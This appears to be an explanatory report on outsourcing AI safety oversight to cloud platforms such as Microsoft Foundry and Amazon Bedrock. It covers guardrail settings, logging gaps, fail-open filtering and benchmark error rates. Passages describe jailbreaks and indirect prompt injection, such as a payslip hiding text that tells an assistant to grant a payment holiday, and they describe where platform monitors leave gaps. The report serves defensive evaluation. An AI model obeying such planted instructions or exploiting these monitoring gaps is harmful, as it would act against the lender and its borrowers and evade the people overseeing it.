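# Can AI safety oversight be outsourced to deployment platforms?

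## What would it mean to outsource safety oversight to a platform?

A deployment platform is an online service through which businesses and public bodies run AI models, often ones trained by another company. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own some of the largest. Customers pay for access to the models and, increasingly, for safety tools that come with them. The main tools are guardrails (automatic checks on a model's inputs and outputs, or on the actions an AI system attempts), activity logs, and policy enforcement (technical rules about which models, data and tools a system may use and which actions it may take). *AGL-1* (2026), a paper on how large companies manage AI, lists many such products and concludes that governance is becoming another layer of the platform.

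A business that buys the bundle can leave some of its safety oversight to the platform. Oversight here means watching an AI system in use, stopping or correcting harmful behaviour, and keeping records good enough for someone else to check. Authorities may like the arrangement too, since a few platforms are easier to supervise than thousands of businesses. Its reliability depends partly on what the business has handed over, and people use "outsourcing" to mean at least three different things.

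### From the model to the borrower

The chain starts with the model developer, the company that trains the model. The platform runs the model and adds its own checks. The deployer is the business or public body that uses an AI system with customers, staff or citizens. The chain ends with the affected person, who may have had no say in any of it.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same sequence, but reserves "deployer" for firms in the middle that adapt a model and calls the bank that finally uses it the "user". Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, however, the bank is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

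A mid-sized consumer lender with a small software team might run a customer assistant on a cloud platform. The assistant answers questions about loans and can change a payment date by calling a tool, here the lender's own software that writes the new date into the borrower's account. An AI system that carries out tasks by calling other software, as this one does, is usually called an agent.

Suppose a borrower has a payment due on the 1st, gets her wages on the 5th, and writes to her lender to ask whether the payment can move. The platform's filters scan her message. A model trained by another company writes a reply, following instructions from the lender's staff. The filters scan the reply, a tool changes the date, and the borrower sees only the lender's name on the screen.

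The assistant's two jobs carry different risks. She can query a wrong interest figure before she acts on it, but if the assistant moves the wrong payment, the change has already happened. Reed and colleagues make roughly the same distinction, between AI that presents information for a human to act on and AI that puts its own decisions into effect.

Real supply chains are much messier than this one. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps the industry using more than 13,000 public documents, such as news articles and press releases, and identifies about 9,700 organisations. The map is a network because a company can be a supplier in one relationship and a customer in another. Its records show OpenAI serving its models through Google Cloud, which belongs to one of its main rivals, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accessing OpenAI's models through a licence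 with Microsoft's platform. A language model extracted these relationships from the documents. The researchers checked 50 of them by hand and found 45 correct on every point, but for four of the other five they could no longer check the sources. The map covers the big model developers most thoroughly, so a lender of this size would probably not appear in it.

One company can also hold several places in the same chain. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for American lawmakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) divide the industry into seven stages, from chip makers to end users, and note that Google is a cloud provider, a data supplier, a model developer and a deployer. They advise lawmakers to regulate by role, regardless of corporate boundaries. The advice also applies to the lender's case. If the lender picks one of the platform owner's own models, it relies on the same company to train the model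 and to check its output.

If the model and the platform come from different companies, the lender is subject to two sets of rules, neither of which it wrote. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of Google's platform, which runs a check for suspected child abuse images on pictures that customers send to Anthropic's models, separately from Anthropic's filters. This second layer helps regulators because the model developer cannot switch it off, but it can lead to refusals that a deployer can neither configure nor appeal.

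### Why deployers want to buy it

The simplest reason to outsource oversight is a shortage of specialists. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a guide for British regulators, describes several common ways to obtain an AI system, including the lender's, which is to send queries to a model that runs on another company's computers. Brown notes that such a customer may understand the system in outline but lack the expertise to monitor its risks or correct errors in the underlying model. Hiring would solve only part of this, because a good engineer at the lender could find and report a fault in the model but could not retrain it while it belongs to another company.

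Cost also favors relying on the platform. Building and testing a filter costs about the same whether it protects ten thousand customers or ten million. The lender would bear that expense alone, while a platform can spread it over all its deployers. Cen and colleagues argue more generally that supply chains form because specialists are more efficient, but that firms come to depend on those specialists. Regulation adds to the pressure. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, warn that rules can burden smaller firms disproportionately. They are writing about firms that modify other companies' models, which arguably include the lender once it has connected a tool.

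Outsourcing also saves time, because the lender's staff can switch on a ready-made filter far sooner than they could collect examples of bad conversations and use them to build and test their own. A platform's owner can act quickly when something goes wrong, too. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that cloud companies already measure their customers' usage closely for billing and can withdraw access in real time.

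Cost and speed are reasons to buy a platform's safety checks, but they don't show that the checks work. The argument from expertise is better, but it covers only one kind of expertise. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the companies that supply models usually have more technical skill and resources, while those closer to the customer understand the setting and the uses. The platform's engineers may know a lot about how language models fail but nothing about how the lender charges interest.

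The missing knowledge also does not pass easily along the chain. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a business at the end of the chain may not know the risks it is supposed to manage. Suppliers keep information to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. Sometimes a supplier has created a risk without noticing. And some risks come from the way two suppliers' technologies interact, so nobody could have foreseen them before the system was in use. The lender's date-changing tool could produce this third kind of risk. The model and the tool may each work well, but the model may still pass the tool a date in American order when the tool is built to read British order.

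Microsoft, which owns one of the big platforms, helped fund Reed's research. The paper concludes that suppliers further up the chain should share responsibility, a conclusion that is not obviously convenient for Microsoft.

### Task, judgement and accountability

The simplest thing to outsource is a task with an instruction clear enough that someone can check afterwards whether the supplier carried it out. Examples of such instructions are "block any reply that contains another customer's account number" and "keep a record of every date change". Businesses have bought services like this for decades, and running a filter can be outsourced in the same way.

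Deciding what the filter should look for is harder to outsource, because someone has to judge what counts as harm in this particular use. Suppose the borrower writes that she has lost her job and cannot pay this month. The assistant offers to move her payment by three weeks, and she accepts. The exchange is polite, and every statement in it is true. But if interest builds up daily, the delay costs her money, and she may need a proper hardship arrangement more than three extra weeks. Whether the assistant has harmed her depends on the terms of the loan, what else the lender could have offered, and how much the lender thinks an assistant should volunteer to someone in trouble, none of which is in the text that the filter scans.

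Curl and Rozenshtein cite Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument that safety is not a property of a model, because the same output can be harmless in one context and harmful in another. Writing about marketplaces and social networks, Curl and Rozenshtein also say that platforms are badly placed to prevent harms that depend on information they lack or on "judgment calls they cannot reliably make at scale". The same reasoning seems to apply to a cloud service with thousands of deployers, though each deployer can tell the service what to look for, which gives it an advantage over a marketplace.

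A deployer can hand over a judgement without noticing. Somebody at the platform or the model developer chose the filter's default categories and sensitivity. If the lender's staff leave those defaults alone, they accept another company's view of what is harmful while believing they bought a routine service. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in business decisions, uses the term "stacked delegation" for a closely related situation, in which an organisation delegates judgement to an AI system and an outside vendor sets the system's limits. The vendor's limits can be too strict for the lender as easily as too loose. A filter that blocks anything resembling financial advice might stop the assistant from telling a borrower that early repayment would save her money.

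Accountability is the obligation to answer for the result. Someone has to explain to the borrower what happened, correct her account, compensate her if she has lost money, and satisfy the regulator that it will not happen again. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of research on AI governance, recommends assigning these duties before a system goes live, in a table that names who is responsible for validation, approval, day-to-day operation, independent audit, incident response, redress for users, and notice to regulators. In the lender's case, the platform's owner could plausibly run the filters day to day, but it is much harder to see how it could handle redress for a borrower whose name it does not know.

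A contract can shift some of the cost to a supplier, which may agree to manage certain risks or to pay when it fails. But the law, not the contract, determines whom the borrower or the regulator will hold to account. Reed and colleagues think the regulated business should stay primarily responsible even if its suppliers come to share the burden. If nobody assigns responsibility beforehand, people tend to assume it belongs to someone else. Brown cites interviews with 27 AI practitioners who readily acknowledged that their systems could do harm but nearly always saw addressing it as someone else's job.

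A deployer can hand over any one of the three and keep the others. The lender might pay another company to run the filters but write its own definition of harm and answer for the outcome, as in an ordinary purchase. The arrangement is worrying when the lender has handed over the judgement but still has to answer for it. Reed and colleagues draw on two legal scholars, Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that accountability makes sense only where the same party knows about a risk and can control it. A lender that relies on another company's defaults has too little knowledge and too little control.

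### Five tests of a dependable intermediary

A platform between an authority and the businesses it supervises is an intermediary, and the authority and the lender have similar reasons to ask whether they can depend on it. Brown offers regulators four principles for dividing duties along a supply chain: transparency, incentives, efficacy and accountability. These also work fairly well for deciding whether to rely on one company in the chain, with some changes. Efficacy should be split in two, because a filter can be very accurate about the wrong things. Accountability is better left until last, because how to divide it sensibly depends on how the platform does on everything else. Brown's list also omits sudden failure, a main concern for Cen and colleagues, who warn that a local fault can spread through the whole system when many organisations depend on a few suppliers. Adding it gives five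 tests.

1. **It covers the relevant harms.** For the lender these include a misleading answer about interest and a payment moved to the wrong date, along with the abuse and leaked personal data that any chatbot's owner would worry about.
2. **It detects them accurately.** A filter can fail by a miss, when it lets a harmful case through, or by a false alarm, when it flags a harmless one. The lender's customers pay for both. A miss may cost a borrower a late fee, and a false alarm may leave someone in difficulty with a refusal when she needed an answer.
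3. **It has reason to be strict.** The platform's owner should be better off for stopping harmful use, even when the customer it has to stop is paying well.
4. **Others can inspect its work.** The lender, an outside auditor or an authority should be able to find out what the checks did in a given case, and to test them, without taking the owner's word for it.
5. **It keeps working under stress.** Stress could be a deliberate attack, an outage, a rushed update to the model, or a fault that reaches every deployer on the same afternoon.

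The tests apply to a particular use of a particular service. Filters that are adequate for an assistant that suggests recipes might be inadequate for one that can alter a loan account. The tests also differ in how much the lender can find out alone. Its staff could make a start on the first in a day by listing what could go wrong for a borrower and comparing the list with the categories the platform's filters cover. They would make much less progress on the third and fifth, which depend on how the platform's owner makes money and what thousands of other deployers are doing at the time.

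## What do platforms check, record and enforce?

Two of the best-documented platforms are Microsoft Foundry and Amazon Bedrock, which is part of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Microsoft and Amazon publish long manuals for their safety tools. The manuals show which checks exist, which ones are on, and what happens when one triggers, but not how often the tools make mistakes.

Suppose the borrower writes to the lender's assistant in late March to ask whether her payment can move from 1 April to 5 April. Her message is checked and sent to the model, which calls the date-changing tool and gets a result. The reply is then checked, and an entry is added to a log. Most of the checks are optional, and the lender chooses which to use.

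### Her message goes in

A guardrail on Foundry is a set of controls. Each control specifies a risk, where to look for it, and what action to take. Microsoft offers four places to look, which it calls intervention points: the user's input, a tool call, the tool's response, and the final output.

Classifiers (AI models that sort text into categories) rate each input message for hate and unfairness, sexual content, violence, and self-harm. Each rating is safe, low, medium or high. By default, Microsoft blocks text rated medium or high, and for models that generate images it also blocks content rated low. Another classifier labels each message as a jailbreak or not. A jailbreak is an attempt to make the model ignore its rules, for instance by asking it to play a character who has none.

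A question about a payment date is safe in every category, but the settings matter more for a borrower in distress. Under Microsoft's definitions, a message that describes thoughts of self-harm and asks for help is low severity, so by default it reaches the model. If the lender's staff choose the strictest threshold to be careful, Foundry blocks the message and returns an error to the lender's software. Unless a programmer has planned for that error, the customer may see only that something went wrong.

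The staff could also choose the wrong setting by following Microsoft's documentation. A threshold of "low" is the strictest because it flags everything from mild content upwards, and an older Microsoft page describes it that way. Microsoft's newer pages, however, label low "least restrictive" and high "most restrictive", which looks like a mistake. A lender that relied on the newer labels to get the strictest filter would select "high" and get the weakest one available without special permission.

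The filter has two other limits. According to Microsoft, the input check for these harms covers only the user's latest message in Foundry's standard chat format, so it could miss a request spread over several messages. Microsoft also trained and tested the harm classifiers in only eight languages. Polish is not one of them, so a lender with many Polish-speaking customers would have to do its own testing in Polish.

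Bedrock offers a longer menu. AWS's *Create your guardrail* describes six types of policy, which a deployer can combine.

| Policy type | How it works | Possible use for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Content filters | Classifiers look for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks | Blocking abuse, or an attempt to override the lender's instructions |
| Denied topics | The filter detects subjects that the deployer has defined | Keeping the assistant away from investment advice |
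| Word filters | The filter looks for exact matches with a list | Blocking swear words or a competitor's name |
| Sensitive information filters | A classifier finds personal data from its context, and the deployer can add fixed patterns | Masking an account number |
| Contextual grounding checks | The check compares a reply with a source document and with the user's question | Catching an interest rate that is not in the loan terms |
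| Automated reasoning checks | The check translates a reply into formal logic and tests it against the deployer's rules | Testing a promised extension against the hardship policy |

Bedrock checks her message against the chosen policies in parallel to save time. If any policy triggers a block, she gets a message the lender prepared in advance and Bedrock discards any answer from the model, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*.

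The two platforms' settings look alike, but Foundry's harm thresholds are based on how severe the content is, whereas Bedrock's content filters are based on how confident the classifier is that the content is harmful. In an example from AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter at high strength blocks text even when the classifier has low confidence that it is violent. A "high" setting is therefore strict on Bedrock but lax on Foundry, so a lender that changed platforms could not copy its settings across.

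Google's equivalent, Model Armor, screens prompts and responses for harmful content, prompt attacks, personal data and malicious links. A customer's administrators can set a minimum level of protection for all their projects.

### The model developer's own safeguards

Once her message has passed, the platform sends it to the model, whose developer may run its own checks. The lender can tune a platform's filters but not the developer's checks.

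Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Microsoft says that on Foundry, extra classifiers on the model's input and output may refuse requests that trigger Anthropic's "dual-use" policies, which cover knowledge that can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists automatic fallback to another model among the features that Foundry does not support, so the lender's own software has to detect the refusal and send the request elsewhere. The software could easily miss it, because a refusal comes back with the code for a successful response and a label giving "refusal" as the reason the model stopped.

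A question about a loan payment should rarely set off such a classifier. The arrangement protects the public from the lender as well as from the lender's customers. A filter that the lender could loosen would not protect the public from a careless lender. But a developer that writes one policy for every deployer cannot fit it to the lender's business.

Choosing another company's model can also remove a layer of checks. Foundry's guardrails apply by default to models that Microsoft sells, but Claude counts as a partner's product. As of May 2026, Microsoft told customers that Foundry had no built-in content filtering for Claude models at deployment and that they should configure their own. A lender that switched to Claude within the same Foundry account would gain Anthropic's safeguards but could lose Microsoft's default filters without anyone deciding to turn them off.

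### The assistant changes the date

The model writes a tool call, which names the tool and the values to pass to it, because it cannot edit the borrower's account itself. Suppose it passes "04/05/2026", meaning 5 April in American order, but the lender's tool reads the date in British order as 4 May.

Foundry can scan the call before the tool runs. Microsoft says that if a control blocks the call, the tool does not run and the agent stops until the user writes again. But several of the available controls are the same ones that scan her message, and one of these, the hate classifier, will not flag a date. The most relevant control, task adherence, is still in preview. It looks for mismatches between what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do. It might well catch an attempt to close her account, but it would probably miss the problem with the date, because "04/05/2026" is correct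 in American order and nothing in the conversation shows how the lender's tool will read it.

Whether the scan runs depends on how the lender has connected the tool. Microsoft lists eight kinds of tool that support it, including Azure Functions, a service for running small pieces of code. The lender can still add the control to its guardrail for other kinds of tool, but it will have no effect. Both tool-related intervention points are also in preview, and Microsoft advises against using its previews in live systems.

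AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (June 2026) describes a different kind of check, which a deployer's software can request at any step of an agent's work. It covers harmful content, prompt attacks and personal data, and returns scores for severity and confidence, but never blocks anything. The lender's programmers choose what happens at each score, which suits an agent whose steps carry different risks. If they forget the line of code that stops the tool, the tool will change the date even when the check returns a worrying score.

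Permissions are a cruder control but may work better for this kind of error. In an example from Microsoft, an agent that summarises documents has permission only to read files, so even an attacker who takes it over cannot change or delete them. The lender could let its assistant change due dates but not balances. It could also make the tool refuse any date more than 14 days after the original one, which would have stopped the move to 4 May. Such a rule gives the same result every time, and an auditor can read it. The platform supplies some of the mechanisms for enforcing these limits, but only the lender knows that 14 days is the right number.

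Deployers can restrict tools as well as data. Microsoft (2026) advises keeping a list of approved tool suppliers and enabling only the tools an agent needs, because an outsider who maintains a tool can rewrite its description, which the model reads along with its other instructions. The agent cannot reliably tell the new text from its owner's orders.

Microsoft has a preview feature that turns some of these choices into a questionnaire, which could help a small team. According to Microsoft, the questions include whether the public will use the agent, whether it handles sensitive data, and whether it can take consequential actions such as modifying records. If the answer to the last question is yes, the feature adds task adherence and a check on actions. The lender would probably end up with a better configuration than it would have chosen alone, though none of the questions is about loans.

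When the tool finishes, it sends back a confirmation. Foundry can scan this result for an indirect attack, meaning instructions that a third party has hidden in material the agent processes. The usual example is a document, such as a payslip that a borrower uploads with invisible text telling the assistant to grant a three-month payment holiday. If the scan finds such text in a tool's result, the agent stops and does not save the result. A document that the lender's software puts straight into the prompt is scanned this way only if the software marks where the document begins and ends. Microsoft says that an extra defence, which re-encodes documents so that the model trusts them less, is off by default and does not yet work for agents.

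Stopping the agent at this stage does not undo what the tool has already done. If the scan of the confirmation triggers a block, the borrower's conversation breaks off, but her payment date has already changed.

### The reply comes back

The assistant now writes that the payment has moved. Foundry checks the reply for the same four harms and, by default, for known copyrighted text and code. Bedrock checks it against the policies the lender has chosen, then passes it on unchanged, masks personal details, or replaces it with the lender's standard message.

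Neither platform checks by default whether the reply is true. Grounding checks are the ordinary filters that come closest to doing this. On Bedrock, the lender could supply its loan terms and have the platform flag a reply that departs from them. Foundry's version is in preview and does not work for agents.

The automated reasoning checks described in AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* go further. The lender uploads a document, such as its hardship policy, and the service extracts variables and logical rules from it. The lender's staff review the rules and test them on sample questions. When the assistant is live, language models translate each answer into those variables, and the service tests whether the result contradicts the rules. It can also flag an answer that breaks no rule but fails to address one that applies.

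That last ability could help the borrower who has lost her job. If the hardship policy requires staff to mention a hardship arrangement to anyone who reports losing work, the check might flag a reply that offers her three more weeks without mentioning one. The lender would need to have written the rule clearly enough for the service to extract it, and the translation would have to treat "they let me go on Friday" as losing a job.

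The check has significant limits for a lender. It supports only American English and cannot run on a reply that appears word by word. A verdict of "valid" covers only what the variables capture. AWS gives the example of a pupil with a fake doctor's note, whose excuse may pass if no variable records whether the note is real. The service may also time out on arithmetic with exponents, which compound interest uses, so it may be unable to verify a lender's interest calculations. The check only reports its result, so the lender's software has to choose whether to send the reply, rewrite it or ask the borrower a question.

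The ordinary filter sometimes doesn't run. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* states that if Foundry's filtering system is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering". The response carries the usual success code, with an error message in the field that normally holds the filter's results. Engineers call this failing open. Failing closed would mean withholding the reply until the filter recovered. The lender would probably prefer to withhold the reply, but it can do so only if its programmers know to check for the error message.

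Companies can also choose to show replies sooner, before they have been checked. Foundry normally holds back each piece of a reply until it has passed the filter. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes another mode, available with permission, in which customers see text as the model writes it and the filter checks it afterwards. Microsoft recommends the normal mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, which would include the lender's.

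### What is on, and who can turn it off

| | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | No guardrail until the deployer creates one | For text models that Microsoft sells: four harm filters at medium, plus checks for jailbreaks and copyrighted material |
| Deployer must set up | Every policy, and logging | Checks on personal data, hidden instructions, tool calls and tool results, and audit records |
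| Deployer can loosen | Any policy; each content category can go down to "none" | Harm thresholds freely; switching them off normally needs Microsoft's approval |
| Not covered | Embedding, reranking and image-generation models; reasoning text | Audio models such as Whisper; tools outside the supported list |

A lender that configures nothing is safer on Foundry than on Bedrock. Microsoft applies a basic filter by default on Foundry and requires approval to remove it, whereas on Bedrock someone has to build the guardrail. But building one forces that person to think about what to filter, which a lender that keeps Foundry's defaults may never do.

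Some exclusions matter little to the lender. Embedding models turn text into numbers for searching, and reranking models sort search results, so neither writes anything to a customer. But Bedrock's guardrails also do not check the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If the lender displays that text, customers or staff will see unfiltered output. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* notes that a deployer can also choose to have only part of the prompt checked, leaving out the search results and the conversation so far.

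Foundry's defaults also have gaps that depend on how the lender builds its assistant. If an agent has its own guardrail, that guardrail completely replaces the one on the underlying model, so a colleague who builds an agent could undo the strict filters a security team set on the model. A hosted agent, which the deployer packages as its own software and Microsoft runs, has no guardrail if its definition leaves out the guardrail setting, according to Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent*. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* describes an on-off switch for the filter on one older way of deploying models. A programmer can also name a different guardrail for a single request.

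A large deployer can enforce some of this itself. Microsoft describes how administrators with the right permissions can set minimum guardrails for every model across a subscription, list exceptions, and see which deployments fall short. The platform identifies violations and offers a "Fix now" button, but a person has to press it. Because the administrators also set the minimum, the tool can show whether the deployer follows its own policy, but not whether that policy is good.

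Platforms also enforce their own rules against deployers. Microsoft monitors for signs that customers are breaking its terms. When its reviewers confirm a pattern of abuse, Microsoft notifies the customer by email, usually gives it a chance to explain or fix the problem, and may suspend its access if it does neither. This monitoring might catch a fraudster who sets up a fake lender to collect bank details, but it is much less likely to catch a real lender whose assistant explains interest badly, because no term of service covers that and no classifier screens for it.

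### What the log keeps

Logging is off by default on Bedrock. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* explains that once the lender turns it on, each entry records the time, the model, the account and software identity that made the request, and the full input and output. Tool results go back to the model in its next input, so a complete log should contain both the tool call with "04/05/2026" and the tool's confirmation. An investigator could reconstruct the mistake from those two records.

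The entry records the identity of the lender's software, which makes every request for every customer, so it does not identify the borrower. The lender can attach its own labels, such as a case number, but AWS does not require any. The listed fields also do not show which version of the filters was running. AWS updates the models behind its filters automatically, so someone who replays the conversation months later may be testing a different filter from the one that let it through. The log covers only one of Bedrock's connection points, so requests that the lender's programmers send through a newer one, bedrock-mantle, do not appear in it.

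Foundry's records also depend on configuration. Microsoft says its tracing tools can follow an agent's run from start to finish, including reasoning steps and tool calls. To keep audit records of prompts and responses, the lender has to license and enable Purview, a separate compliance product. Microsoft does not store prompts or responses for content filtering. The filter returns its ratings to the lender's software with each response, and if the software discards them, the lender may have no record that a check took place.

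Bedrock's logs are kept in the lender's own storage, and the lender decides who can open them and how long to keep them. This helps confidentiality, but an auditor or regulator investigating the lender has to ask the lender for the evidence. The logs also create a privacy problem because they include blocked content in plain text, presumably including the account number that a filter stopped the borrower from seeing. AWS suggests that customers who dislike this turn the logs off, which would leave no record of what the filter blocked.

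Anthropic recommends that customers on Foundry keep at least 30 days of logs. That is enough to investigate an attack noticed the same week, but it may be too short for a complaint about a loan. The borrower whose payment moved to 4 May might first learn of the change from a late fee on her next statement, and the log entry could be gone by the time she has complained and the lender has investigated. Some laws set longer minimum periods.

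In principle, a supplier's copy could fill the gap. Under a later version of Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, customers can choose whether Microsoft's cloud or Anthropic hosts the model. If Anthropic hosts it, Anthropic handles the prompts and replies itself. But it also offers zero data retention, under which it does not keep them. A lender has good reason to want this, because its customers' messages contain details of their salaries, debts and illnesses. Without a copy at Anthropic, nobody outside the lender can check its account of events, and Anthropic cannot search past conversations to see whether somebody tried the same trick on other lenders.

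Even a perfect log of conversations misses much of the harm, which happens outside them. The borrower who accepted three extra weeks appears in the log as a satisfied customer, and her extra interest shows up only in the loan system. If the filter wrongly blocks a borrower's message and she closes the window and misses her payment, the log shows one blocked message and nothing after it, as it would for someone who was only testing the filter. The lender could find both borrowers by comparing its logs with its loan accounts, which the platform has never seen.

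## How often do guardrails get it wrong?

The platforms' manuals describe every setting but give no error rates. Outside researchers have measured some, and a product that looks good in one test can look almost useless in another. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted and what they tested on.

### Rare harm and false alarms

A filter's detection rate, often called recall, is the share of harmful cases it flags. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Its precision is the share of its flags that are correct, which depends on how common harmful cases are as well as on the filter.

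Suppose the lender's assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a guardrail detects 90% of the harmful ones and falsely flags 1% of the harmless ones. It catches 900 harmful conversations and misses 100. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless conversations, so only 900 of its 10,890 flags are correct, a precision of about 8%.

This filter is fairly good, but its precision is low because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. If the guardrail blocks automatically, it wrongly blocks 9,990 harmless conversations. If it sends flags to the lender's staff instead, they read about eleven harmless conversations for each harmful one they find.

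The misses are harder to find because they make up only about one in every 9,900 of the 989,110 unflagged conversations. An employee who read 1,000 unflagged conversations at random would probably find no misses and might conclude that the filter catches everything.

The lender can change the balance by moving the threshold. The 90% setting below is the one just described, and the rates for the other two are invented but plausible.

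| Setting | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Strict | 95% | 3% | 950 | 50 | 29,970 | 3% |

Going from the middle setting to the strict one catches 50 more harmful conversations but adds 19,980 false alarms, about 400 for each extra catch. That might be worth it if a missed conversation could lead to a death, but probably not if it would only lead to a late fee.

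Test sets tend to hide this problem because they contain a far higher share of harmful content than real traffic does. Many studies also report a single score, F1, which combines precision (P) and detection rate (R) as 2PR/(P + R). At the middle setting, the filter would score about 94 out of 100 on a test that is half harmful and half harmless, but only 15 on the lender's million conversations.

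### What outsiders measured

The broadest recent comparison is *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), by three researchers who don't work for companies that sell guardrails. *BELLS-O* tested 24 systems on 1,100 plainly harmful requests in 11 categories and 300 plainly harmless ones. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, which checks for the same four harms as Foundry's default filter, flagged 52.9% of the harmful requests and 1.7% of the harmless ones. That result is only indicative because Azure's system was run once, while the others were run five times.

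The 52.9% reflects which harms Azure covers as much as how accurately it detects them. Azure caught 90% or more of the requests about hate, sexual content and self-harm, and 74% of those about physical harm. It caught 26% of requests in the category that includes scams and fraud, and 7% of those about cyberattacks, which are not among the four harms it covers. A lender that read only the overall figure might think the service was inaccurate, but much of the shortfall is in categories it does not cover.

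OpenAI's free moderation tool caught 74.1% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, caught 89.6% but flagged 20.3% of the harmless requests, which would mean about 203,000 false alarms in the lender's million conversations. Qwen3Guard, a downloadable model, did best, catching 94.9% with no false alarms. However, zero false alarms in 300 harmless requests is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%, or about 13,000 in a million conversations.

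The threshold also affects how much harmful content Qwen3Guard detects. The model sorts content into safe, unsafe and "controversial", and its detection rate drops from 94.9% to 82.3% if controversial content counts as safe. The strict setting, which counts it as unsafe, seems to have no downside here only because the researchers left out borderline requests. A message from a borrower in despair about her debts is much more borderline than anything in the test.

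For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents, kept 68 real chatbot conversations that had gone wrong in public, and rewrote each one so that the chatbot behaved properly. Azure's filters, with prompt-attack detection switched on, flagged 33 of the 68 failures and one of the rewritten versions. OpenAI's tool flagged 8 failures and no rewritten versions, while Lakera flagged 38 failures and 33 rewritten versions.

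The paper reports a 46.5% false positive rate for Lakera, but that figure is the share of Lakera's flags that were wrong (33 of 71). Lakera wrongly flagged 33 of the 68 harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 48.5%. The test also favored filters that read one message at a time, such as Azure's and OpenAI's, because the paper counted a flag on the user's message as a success in the bad conversations but ignored users' messages when counting false alarms.

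*Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails, including Bedrock's, on rules from eight fields, such as finance and law. The rules came from more than 150 policy documents. Language models wrote cases that broke each rule, then harmless counterparts on the same topic. On the finance cases, Bedrock caught 53.0%, OpenAI's newer moderation tool 9.1%, and Azure none. Virtue AI, one of the paper's funders and affiliations, sells guardrails, so it has an interest in showing that existing ones fall short. But the low scores for Azure and OpenAI are unsurprising given the categories those tools were built to cover.

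| | General harmful requests (Waibl and colleagues): detected / false alarms | Real chatbot failures (Le Jeune and colleagues): detected / false alarms | Finance rules (Kang and colleagues): detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 52.9% / 1.7% | 48.5% / 1.5% | 0% |
| Bedrock Guardrails | Not tested | Not tested | 53.0% |
| OpenAI moderation | 74.1% / 2.3% | 11.8% / 0% | 9.1% |
| Lakera Guard | 89.6% / 20.3% | 55.9% / 48.5% | Not tested |

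All three tests appear to be wholly or mainly in English. Determined attackers lower detection rates further.

### Why Amazon's figures look better

AWS's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) reports a detection rate of over 78% and a balanced accuracy of over 88% for the newer "Standard" version of its content filters, across the 14 most common languages. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless content that gets through, so these figures imply a false alarm rate of roughly 2%. On the lender's million conversations, such a filter would catch about 780 harmful ones and raise about 20,000 false alarms.

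Amazon's 78% and the 53.0% that Kang and colleagues found in finance can both be right. On their cybersecurity cases, Bedrock caught 79.7%, very close to Amazon's figure. The rate fell to 33.1% on the rules of legal practice and 27.1% on cases drawn from the EU's AI Act. Bedrock seems to perform about as advertised on harms named in its categories and much worse on rules outside them.

A filter's measured false-positive rate also depends on which harmless examples are used to test it. A recipe is easy to recognize as harmless, but a lawful question about a banned practice shares most of its vocabulary with an unlawful one. A filter that rarely flags recipes could flag these lawful questions much more often.

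The version tested may also explain some of the gap. Amazon launched the Standard version in June 2025, the same month *Poly-Guard* appeared, so *Poly-Guard* probably tested the older Classic version. AWS says Standard improves detection by more than 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, and the full gain applied to finance, Bedrock would still miss about a third of the finance cases. Customers can still choose Classic, which AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* suggests for those who mainly use English, French or Spanish, so two lenders that both use Bedrock Guardrails may have filters of different quality.

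Amazon's marketing is less precise than its blog post. AWS advertises that Bedrock's filters block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images, which is a maximum. It also advertises that automated reasoning checks identify correct answers with "up to 99% accuracy". A lender would care more about how often the checks accept a wrong answer, which can't be determined from that figure.

### Unlawful advice in polite language

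Suppose a borrower asks the assistant whether skipping one payment would hurt her credit record, and the assistant says no. The reply is friendly and contains no words that a filter for hate or violence would flag. But it is false, and in many countries a lender that misled a customer this way would break the law.

Le Jeune and colleagues found that misinformation was the most common problem in the real incidents they studied, at more than a third of the total. They say filters miss it because they usually have no reliable source to check a reply against, and because generic filters don't include the organisation's own rules. Both reasons apply directly to the lender.

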